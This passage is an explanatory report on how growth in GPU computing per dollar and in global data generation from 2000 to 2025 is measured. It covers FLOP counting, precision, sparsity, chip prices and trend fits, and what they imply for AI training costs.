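# Computing per Dollar and Data Generated, 2000 to 2025: How the Trends Are Measured and What They Imply for the Cost of Training AI

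## The quantities being tracked and how growth rates are compared

Explanations of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often cite two growth curves. One shows computing per dollar, or how much arithmetic per second a dollar buys on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train most AI models. The other shows how much data the world generates each year. Both have risen steeply since 2000, and forecasters extend them into the future to estimate what it will cost to train the next AI models.

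Computing per dollar is directly linked to training cost, because dividing the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model by the amount a dollar buys gives a first estimate of the cost. The link for data is looser. Training a model on more text takes more arithmetic and so costs more, but whether the amount of data the world generates each year affects the amount of usable text is a separate question.

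### What a GPU is

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, and *GPU Computing* (Owens, Houston and colleagues, 2008) traces the chip's design to the demands of that job. Real-time graphics needs billions of pixels a second, and each pixel takes hundreds of operations or more. The chip can work on many pixels at once because they hardly depend on one another. A delay on any single pixel matters little, since the eye works in milliseconds and a processor in nanoseconds. GPU designers therefore accepted slow individual operations so that the chip could run a great many at once. An operation on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, might take about 20 clock cycles to complete. A graphics operation on a GPU of 2008 could take thousands, yet the GPU did far more arithmetic per second.

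Neural networks, the type of model behind modern AI, happen to need the same kind of computation. A network stores what it has learned in large grids of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and processes an input mainly by multiplying these grids with other grids. Each matrix multiplication consists of a huge number of small multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that this fit between neural networks and GPUs largely explains when the networks succeeded. Most of the algorithms had existed for decades, but CPUs spent too much time moving data to and from memory to train networks with many layers. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

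Chip makers have since designed GPUs for this use. Google's *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern machine-learning GPU as basically a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 132 of these cores.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. Some papers also give the total in petaflop/s-days. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines one petaflop/s-day as 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which is what a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day.

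Conventions for counting FLOP also differ. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one combined step. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips, counts that step as two FLOP in its *Estimation* guide, as manufacturers normally do when they state a chip's speed. Counting it as one halves the figure.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. For language models a simple rule gives a good approximation:

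training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the number of FLOP that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to work out how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that this takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One computes the correction to a layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter.

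The European Commission (2025) works through several small cases in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which attaches legal duties to models above certain levels of training compute. One is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use. The rule also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the input. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small when the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) is well above a twelfth of the input's length in tokens, but it can matter with very long inputs. "Training tokens" means tokens processed, so repeated text counts every time. In another of the European Commission's cases, a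 model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion training tokens.

Training time is the number of FLOP required divided by the speed the chips actually reach. The Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s as the H100's peak performance, its theoretical maximum speed. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the peak, a share known as utilisation. At 50% utilisation, training the 600-million-parameter model would take about 73,000 hours on one H100, or more than eight years. A thousand H100s at the same utilisation would take about three days.

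Willison (2025) describes a hobby-scale chatbot by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with about 561 million parameters. Training it takes four hours on eight rented H100s, which together cost about $24 an hour, for a total of roughly $100. At the same rate, training the Commission's model would cost about $220,000. That model is barely larger, but it uses far more training tokens, which makes it some 2,000 times as expensive to train.

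Developers often do not publish their token counts. Outsiders can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use, the peak performance per chip and an assumed utilisation. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction.

### Converting between growth rates

Authors state growth in several forms: a percentage per year, a doubling time, the time for a tenfold rise, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. Setting that equal to 2 or to 10 and solving for t gives the conversions:

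- doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)
- orders of magnitude per year = log10(1 + g)

A quantity that grows 37% a year (g = 0.37) doubles every 2.2 years (ln 2 / ln 1.37 = 0.693 / 0.315). It rises tenfold every 7.3 years (ln 10 / ln 1.37 = 2.303 / 0.315). Its growth rate is 0.137 orders of magnitude a year. The banker's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives a doubling time of 1.9 years, which is too short because the shortcut only works well for low rates.

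A multiplier of "5× per year" means growth of 400%, so g is 4. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement in GPUs every five years, which is equivalent to 90% a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to 41% a year. Neither rate takes price into account, so converting them to yearly percentages is not enough to make them comparable with growth in computing per dollar.

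Small differences in the yearly growth rate produce large differences in total growth over 25 years. Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all of them. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI later found that computing per dollar grew 49% a year for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the total growth each rate would produce if it held for 25 years, with the 37% example for comparison.

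| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Orders of magnitude per year | Rise over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 | 9.8 | 0.102 | 360-fold |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 | 8.2 | 0.122 | 1,150-fold |
| Worked example | 37% | 2.20 | 7.3 | 0.137 | 2,600-fold |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 | 6.9 | 0.146 | 4,300-fold |
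| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.74 | 5.8 | 0.173 | 21,000-fold |

Over 25 years, growth of 40% a year instead of 33% nearly quadruples the result. Statistical uncertainty within a single estimate has a similar effect. The 95% confidence interval around the 2.46-year doubling time runs from 2.24 to 2.72 years. Over the same 25 years, a doubling time of 2.24 years would mean a rise of about 2,300-fold, and one of 2.72 years a rise of about 580-fold.

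Trends are easiest to combine in orders of magnitude, because these can be added and subtracted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Computing per dollar has grown 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023. The difference is 0.53, so spending on a training run would have to grow about 3.4× a year to make it up. The same page gives 3.5× a year for the growth of training costs. The agreement is only approximate because the periods do not match exactly, but it suggests that most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets and a small part from cheaper computing. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for the period since 2010, over which training compute grew 4.4× a year.

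### Bytes, stocks and flows

Data is measured in bytes. A byte is eight bits, roughly enough to store one letter of English text. Each larger unit is 1,000 times the one before: kilobyte (10^3 bytes), megabyte (10^6), gigabyte (10^9), terabyte (10^12), petabyte (10^15), exabyte (10^18) and zettabyte (10^21). Some software uses steps of 1,024 instead, which makes a kilobyte about 2% larger and a zettabyte about 18% larger.

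Estimates of the world's data are now in zettabytes, while training text is measured in tokens, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 96 gigabytes of web text, which contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 4.2 bytes per token, though the ratio varies with the language and with how the software splits words. At that rate, the 36 trillion tokens in the Commission's example would take up about 150 terabytes, and one zettabyte is more than six million times that amount.

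A figure for data can describe a stock or a flow. A stock is what exists at one moment, such as everything stored on the world's hard drives on 31 December. A flow is what people and machines create, send or consume over a period, usually a year. For example, the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds a stock of about 500 trillion words of unique text, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 3 petabytes at the ratio of bytes per word in Kaplan and colleagues' data. Epoch AI expects this stock to grow by half by 2030. The extra 250 trillion words would be the net flow, additions minus deletions.

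The yearly flow of data can be much larger than the stock. A video call creates data that nobody keeps, and a film that a million people stream counts once in a stock of unique data but a million times in a flow of data consumed. The best-known curve of data generated, the research firm IDC's Global DataSphere, measures the flow of all data created, captured, copied or consumed in a year. Dividing such a figure by the amount in storage, or joining an early estimate of one kind to a later estimate of the other, produces meaningless growth rates.

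### Why the GPU series does not start in 2000

A curve of computing per dollar on GPUs cannot run unbroken from 2000 to 2025, because the GPUs of 2000 could not do general-purpose computing. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) dates the first GPU to 1999, when Nvidia introduced the GeForce 256. That chip carried out a fixed sequence of graphics steps, and programmers could adjust its settings but could not run their own calculations on it. Parts of the sequence became programmable from 2001, but Owens and colleagues explain that programmers still had to present any other work as drawing. They specified a shape that covered part of the screen, had the chip run the calculation at each pixel, and treated the finished image as the answer. Researchers ran some neural networks on GPUs in this period, but it was specialist work.

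In November 2006, Nvidia launched the GeForce 8800, whose 128 small processors could all run ordinary programs as well as graphics. On 16 February 2007, it released a public test version of CUDA, software that let programmers write for these chips in C, a common programming language (Nvidia, 2007). In the announcement, Nvidia suggested using it for seismic processing, bioscience and financial modelling.

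Epoch AI left out GPUs from before 2006, partly because they were very different from later GPUs and partly because it could not check their speeds. Of the 15 entries on its list of these older products, 14 had no FLOP/s figure in their specifications. Epoch AI also says that the early data "looks fishy in the graph".

Any curve that reaches back to 2000 therefore either joins GPU figures to CPU figures, which have their own price series, or extends the GPU trend back to years before the hardware it measures was on sale. At 37% a year, computing per dollar rises about 400-fold from 2006 to 2025 and 2,600-fold from 2000 to 2025, but no GPU data support the extra factor of more than six.

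## What counts as a GPU's performance and what counts as its price

Computing per dollar is a chip's speed in FLOP/s divided by its price. Nvidia publishes eight speeds for one version of its H100 chip but rarely sets an official retail price for chips of this class. Anyone who plots the ratio over time therefore has to choose one speed and one price for each chip, and those choices can change the result more than a decade of technical progress does.

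### How manufacturers calculate peak performance

Nearly all studies of computing per dollar use peak performance. Manufacturers calculate this figure from the chip's design:

peak performance = arithmetic units × FLOP per unit per cycle × clock speed

The clock speed is the number of cycles the chip runs through each second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI, gives an example in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Nvidia's K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013, has 15 multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia groups its arithmetic units. Each block has 64 units for 64-bit numbers. A unit completes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, per cycle, and the clock runs at 745 MHz, or 745 million cycles a second:

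15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million ≈ 1.43 trillion FLOP/s

Each multiprocessor also has 192 units for 32-bit numbers. *Calculation of the maximum performance of the Tesla K40 GPU*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, puts their combined peak at 4.29 trillion FLOP/s, three times as much from the same chip. The formula also works for later models. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100, the previous model, the A100, has 6,912 units for 32-bit numbers and a top clock speed of 1.41 GHz. That gives 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the official figure.

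### Precision and tensor cores

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the rest hold the significant digits. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64), but neural networks work well with far fewer. Nvidia (2022) describes two 8-bit formats in its introduction to the H100. One has four exponent bits and three digit bits. The other has five and two, so it covers a wider range less accurately. A 4-bit number (FP4) can take at most 16 values.

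Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech. Nvidia added hardware for FP64 in 2008, FP16 in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. Because GPUs from before 2016 could only imitate 16-bit arithmetic in software, Del Sozzo and colleagues use their FP32 speed in place of an FP16 speed.

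Tensor cores brought a separate jump in performance. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. In one cycle, each of the first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, could multiply two 4×4 grids of FP16 numbers and add a third grid, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. On the A100, the tensor cores reach 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, four times the rate of the ordinary units. They can only do this one kind of operation, so the ordinary units still handle everything else in a network.

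Part of the speedup from one chip to another can come from a change of number format rather than better hardware. Nvidia advertised the H100 as about six times as fast as the A100. It attributed the gain to 22% more multiprocessors, tensor cores that are twice as fast, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and another doubling from the switch from FP16 to FP8. When both chips use FP16, the H100 is only 3.2 times as fast.

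The circuits for each format also take up space on the chip, so a designer can speed up one format at the expense of another. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of the best 2025 GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, AMD's chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in FP16 and 63 times as fast in FP64, while Nvidia's was about seven times as fast in FP32. AI Impacts suspects that some of the rapid fall in the price of 16-bit computing came from designers giving it more of the chip rather than from more fundamental progress.

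### The doubling for sparse matrices

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. The chip then does half the multiplications in half the time, and Nvidia counts this as double the speed. Most networks do not have zeros in this pattern, so a developer has to set half of the numbers to zero and check that the model still works.

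The doubled figures are easy to mistake for ordinary ones. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, with an asterisk. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, written for users of a university computing service, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the speed is half as high without it. The European Commission uses the halved figure, 989 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's table also lists 989 trillion FLOP/s, but as the speed with sparsity in TF32, the tensor cores' format for 32-bit work.

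In 2024 Huang used the sparse figures to illustrate Nvidia's progress, comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. The gain is about 1,000-fold. Going from 16 bits to 4 would normally account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, which leaves about 130-fold for everything else. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to extending such a curve into the future because designers cannot keep reducing the number of bits.

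### Total processing performance

One way to put different precisions on a common scale is to multiply the speed by the number of bits. The US government does this in its export controls on AI chips, which it introduced in October 2022, and calls the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). The A100 scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which the 2022 controls could apply. The score excludes sparsity and is based on whichever precision gives the highest result. Epoch AI also divides TPP by price to compare chips from different manufacturers.

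TPP removes the effect of precision only where halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, reaches 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 but 14,000 trillion in FP4, about three times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 in FP8 and 56,000 in FP4, which is 2.3 or 3.5 times that of an H100.

The US government dropped an earlier official formula of this kind because it gave cheap machines built from ordinary processors scores similar to those of specialised supercomputers of much greater military importance, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

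### Launch prices and retail prices

The launch price is the simplest choice for the denominator because each chip has only one and it does not change. For gaming GPUs, it is usually the manufacturer's recommended retail price. For data-centre GPUs, it can be hard to find even at launch. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K40* lists the price with a question mark, as "$5499?". Epoch AI uses news reports and price archives to fill in launch prices for its database of more than 180 AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations because they could not find a reliable price.

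A launch price also doesn't reflect later discounts or shortages, so AI Impacts collected 38,138 retail prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020, mostly from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. It considers these prices closer than launch prices to what buyers paid. Retail prices have problems too. Some were brief offers on a handful of cards, so AI Impacts dropped the cheapest 5% of its data. Prices rose in 2017, probably because cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs. The listings do not show how many cards were for sale, and a company that orders thousands of GPUs pays a different price.

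### Estimated transaction prices and procurement costs

The largest buyers of AI chips negotiate privately, so outsiders have to estimate what they pay. For the H100 and the closely related H200, the best clue is Huang's remark that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both numbers are probably rounded, and Epoch AI's own revenue estimate of about $126 billion implies a price nearer $30,000. Press and analyst reports range from $20,000 to $40,000, and some do not make clear whether they include the server. Drawing on all this evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates a price of $27,000–35,000 for 2023 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025.

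Some companies design AI chips for their own use, so there is no sale to the final user. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) with the chip company Broadcom, which arranges production. Google pays the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. Epoch AI uses this cost as the price of a TPU and estimates that in late 2025 the TPU v6e provided almost six times as much TPP per dollar as an H100.

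Much of that lead probably comes from the definition of price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang has put its selling price at $30,000–40,000. The B200's performance per dollar would be five or six times as high at production cost as at its selling price. The comparison is not exact, because Google's cost includes Broadcom's margin. Google does get TPUs at that cost, but a customer who rents one also pays Google's margin.

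### Inflation and the costs a chip price leaves out

A dollar bought less in 2025 than in 2007, so most studies convert prices to the dollars of a single year. AI Impacts and Epoch AI both use the US consumer price index. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted so that readers can choose their own adjustment. The difference is noticeable even over a few years. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. In late-2025 dollars, the early 2023 price was about $32,500, so the fall was 20%.

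A chip also needs a server, a network and electricity. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s and networking parts sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Using the price of the whole server therefore lowers computing per dollar by about 28%. Connecting many servers into a cluster costs extra.

Electricity is a smaller cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which adds up to about 6,100 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use at full power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly $600 a year, or about 2% of the chip's price, not counting cooling and the rest of the server. Leaving electricity out matters more for old or cheap chips, because it is a larger share of their total cost.

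### How far the answers spread for one chip

The table divides the H100's official speeds by Epoch AI's prices for 2023 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation. The tensor-core speeds exclude sparsity except in the last row.

| Speed used | Trillion FLOP/s | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at $30,000 | Billion FLOP/s per dollar at $26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
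| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 16 | 19 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 33 | 38 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 66 | 76 |
| FP8, tensor cores with sparsity | 3,958 | 132 | 152 |

The highest estimate of FLOP/s per dollar is 134 times the lowest. The choice of speed accounts for a factor of 116, and the change in price for a factor of 1.15. For a developer who trains in FP16 without sparsity, the relevant range is 33 to 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

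The choice matters just as much in comparisons over time. At $5,499, the K40 offered 0.78 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP32. Ten years later, an H100 at $30,000 offered almost three times as much in FP32 on its ordinary units, or 42 times as much in FP16 on its tensor cores. The smaller gain applies to software that needs full 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units. The larger gain is more realistic for AI because developers switched to lower precision, though part of it can't be repeated because they can make that switch only once. Published growth rates for computing per dollar also differ a great deal because of this choice.

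### Why real speed is lower

Peak performance assumes that every arithmetic unit finishes an operation in every cycle. In practice, units wait for data, for other chips or for earlier steps in the calculation. Nvidia now also calculates the peak from the boost clock, a speed the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot and slows down. It defined the peak differently for the earlier K40, whose brochure gives 1.4 trillion FLOP/s and presents the boost mode as a source of extra performance.

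How much of its peak performance a GPU achieves depends on the task. Supercomputer operators rank their machines with Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge system of equations and suits GPUs well. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds that H100 and H200 machines achieve 55 to 59 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on it, or 82–88% of the FP64 peak of 66.9 trillion. Large AI training runs typically reach only 30–50% utilisation. At 40% utilisation and with the cost of the server included, the 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar in the table falls to about 11 billion.

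### The gap between arithmetic and memory

A major reason for the waiting is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The K40 could fetch 288 billion bytes a second, so it needed about 15 FP32 operations per byte to keep its units busy. The H100 fetches 3.35 trillion bytes a second, but its tensor cores are so fast that they need about 295 FP16 operations per byte.

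Whether a program can perform that many operations per byte depends on how often it reuses each number. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. In FP16, the two matrices and the result take up 6n² bytes, so there are about n/3 operations per byte if each number moves to or from memory only once. An H100 can therefore reach its peak only if the matrices are at least about 900 numbers wide. The same calculation for the K40 in FP32 gives a width of about 90.

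Training can often meet this requirement because it involves large matrices. Running a finished model can fall far short of it. To write one token for one user, the chip has to fetch every parameter in use, two bytes each in FP16, and uses each for only one multiplication and one addition. That is one FLOP per byte, which limits an H100 to about 0.3% of its peak. Operators serve many users at once so that the chip can use each parameter it fetches in more calculations.

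Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the growing gap between arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic performance rises roughly 6,000-fold over 18 years and bandwidth 40-fold. Part of the arithmetic gain comes from the move from FP32 to FP16, which also halves the bytes per number, so the effective gap is somewhat smaller. Per dollar, bandwidth grew about 8% a year and FP16 performance 41%.

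Other studies also find that computing performance has grown faster than memory bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) finds that peak hardware performance rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips rose 30-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 16-bit performance rose sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth rose only fourfold. Some designers trade memory capacity for bandwidth. The chip company Groq, for example, puts a few hundred megabytes of very fast memory on the processor itself, which gives about 80 trillion bytes a second, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs many chips.

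### The case for and against peak figures

The main argument for using peak performance is that it is available for almost every chip and defined in nearly the same way. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that no benchmark or AI model covers the whole period from 2007 to 2025. A 2007 GPU doesn't have enough memory for a modern language model, and a program from 2007 would leave most of an H100 idle. Peak figures also let researchers study arithmetic and memory separately, while a benchmark result depends on both and on the quality of the software.

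Measured speed is better for deciding which chip to buy today. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that runs current language models on competing chips and reports tokens per second and performance per dollar. Its results go out of date quickly because programmers keep finding ways to make the same hardware run models faster. In *About InferenceX*, the firm also warns that manufacturers often tune the software they submit to fixed benchmarks specifically for those tests. Epoch AI took a middle course in an index published on 9 November 2026, which compares chips for running models by their memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as their FLOP/s.

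Using peak performance distorts growth rates less than it distorts costs. If chips always reached 40% of their peak, actual computing per dollar would be 60% lower than the official figure but would grow at the same rate. A change in utilisation would affect the growth rate, however. If utilisation fell from 50% to 40% over ten years, for example, growth of 37% a year in peak performance per dollar would translate to 34% a year in practice.

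## Trend lines fitted to GPU release and retail prices

A study of computing per dollar starts with a list of GPUs, each with a speed, a price and a date. Researchers plot the points, fit a line and report its slope as a growth rate. Published growth rates for GPUs range from about 15% to 78% a year, mainly because researchers chose different speeds, prices and chips.

### Fitting a straight line to logarithms

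If computing per dollar grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the points lie along a straight line. Researchers therefore fit

log10(computing per dollar) = a + b × year

and choose a and b to make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, which converts to a yearly percentage or a doubling time as shown earlier.

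Fitting the trend to logarithms also keeps the newest chips from dominating the result, because equal percentage errors then count equally. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, FP16 performance ranges from 0.19 billion to 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. In a fit to the raw values, a 20% error on the best chip would have mattered more than a tenfold error on an early one.

The choice of chips also affects the slope. A line through all GPUs describes the typical product, including many gaming cards that no AI developer would buy. A line through the GPUs that appear in machine-learning research is closer to what developers used, but it mixes progress in hardware with changes in what developers chose to buy. A line through only the best-value chip at each date tracks what a careful buyer could get for the money, but it rests on few points, so a single wrong price can distort it.

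### Ordinary processors before 2006

Usable GPU data begin in 2006, so evidence for the early 2000s comes from ordinary processors. The longest series, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by the economist Nordhaus (2007), covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus expressed speed as a multiple of that of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He used addition times for early machines and benchmark results for modern ones. He counted the cost of both the machine and its operation, assuming interest of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

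By this measure, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline after the mid-1940s. From the typical machine of the 1990s to that of 2000–2006, the cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 60.6% a year. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so computing per dollar grew by 83% a year (e^0.606 ≈ 1.83).

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022 using CPU prices and a standard set of benchmarks. They let the slope change in 2005 and 2015. Averaged over four benchmarks, computing per dollar grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year after that. Their table shows 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4% because it lists slopes in base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100 rather than yearly percentages.

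Computing per dollar on CPUs therefore rose about ninefold between 2000 and 2005. Growth of 37% a year, the example rate used earlier for GPUs, would have produced less than a fivefold increase. Extending a GPU trend back to 2000 probably understates how fast computing became cheaper in those years. But the growth rate for 2000–2005 ranges from 29% to 82% a year, depending on the benchmark.

### Launch prices and retail prices

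In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the price of GPU computing fell tenfold every 10–16 years, using launch prices and FP32 speeds taken mostly from Wikipedia. Its second estimate, based on benchmark scores and archived price listings, was a tenfold fall every 12 years. Both declines were much slower than the tenfold fall every four years that it had found for computing hardware over the previous quarter-century.

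For its 2020 study, AI Impacts used the 38,138 retail prices described earlier, without the cheapest 5%. It took the lowest remaining price per FLOP/s in each ten-day period from 2011 to early 2020 and fitted a line through these. The price of FP32 computing fell 13% a year, or tenfold in about 17 years. AI Impacts also refitted the line to many random resamples of the data, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years for the tenfold fall. A 13% fall in price means about 15% more computing per dollar, because 1 / 0.87 is about 1.15.

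For FP16, with data from 2015 to 2020, a tenfold fall took about 10 years. AI Impacts also measured FP16 fused multiply-add, the combined multiplication and addition that tensor cores perform, and found a tenfold fall in 4.5 years, which its summary rounds to 5.

AI Impacts also fitted trends to launch prices and found faster progress, with 12.5 years for FP32, 8 for FP16 and 4 for fused multiply-add. The launch-price data for FP32 go back to 2007. Starting them in 2011 raises the FP32 figure to 13.5 years, still below the 17 years found with retail prices. Discounts on older cards also contribute to the gap. The Radeon HD 5850, the cheapest source of FP32 computing at the start of the retail data, launched at $259 but sold for $184.90 in March 2011. The retail series therefore starts from a lower price and has less room to fall.

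AI Impacts prefers the 17-year figure because retail prices are closer to what buyers paid. The narrow confidence interval overstates the figure's certainty because it covers random variation within one dataset but not faults in the dataset. AI Impacts had a second collection of 319,147 retail prices, which gave a figure of 12 years on its own and 16 years when combined with the first. It distrusted that collection because some prices were plainly wrong, such as 2014 prices for a GPU that came out in 2016.

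The launch price data also has gaps. The lowest price AI Impacts could find was $0.03 per billion FLOP/s in FP32, for a GPU from 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could name a GPU that was cheaper by this measure, and nobody claimed the money in two months.

### All GPUs, machine-learning GPUs and the best value

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, estimated from data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs that FP32 computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. Epoch AI later found problems in these estimates, and the Median Group corrected them. For its own 2022 study, Epoch AI merged the Median Group's data with a list of 413 GPUs by Sun and colleagues (2019). Removing duplicates and older chips left 470 GPUs.

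Removing GPUs from before 2006 matters because points at either end of a period affect the slope most. The speeds of the older chips came from the Median Group's list, and Epoch AI could not find out how they were obtained. Data sheets improved during 2006, when the GeForce 8800 GTX had a FLOP/s figure but the earlier GeForce 7900 GX2 did not.

Across all 470 GPUs, FP32 speed doubled every 2.31 years and computing per dollar every 2.46 years, so the price of a typical GPU rose by only about 2% a year. For the 91 GPUs with FP16 speeds in Epoch AI's data, FP16 computing per dollar doubled every 2.3 years. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so the data do not show that FP16 improved faster than FP32.

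Epoch AI searched 75 papers on milestone models for the GPUs used in machine learning and found 42 GPU models, 26 of which were in its dataset. The doubling time for those 26 is 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years because the sample is so small. Epoch AI doubts that the faster rate reflects better hardware. The older GPUs in the group were average value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so part of the rise probably came from laboratories spending more on top GPUs.

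Computing per dollar grew more slowly among the 57 GPUs that were the best value in a given month than across the full set, so the typical GPU narrowed the gap to the best. Epoch AI concludes that a doubling time of about 2.5 years is the most reliable estimate for GPUs in general and that anything below 2 or above 3 years is implausible.

AI Impacts' estimate of 17 years for a tenfold fall equals a doubling time of 5.1 years, far outside that range. Epoch AI's comparison with earlier work understates the disagreement because its table lists AI Impacts' FP32 result as 14.7 years, a doubling time of 4.4 years. That figure does not appear on AI Impacts' page and lies outside the confidence interval given there. It is close to the midpoint between AI Impacts' results for launch prices (12.5) and retail prices (17), but Epoch AI does not explain how it got the figure. Its table also gives 6.1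 years for fused multiply-add, where AI Impacts gives 5, and only its FP16 figure, 10 years, matches AI Impacts' result.

### Data-centre GPUs and tensor cores

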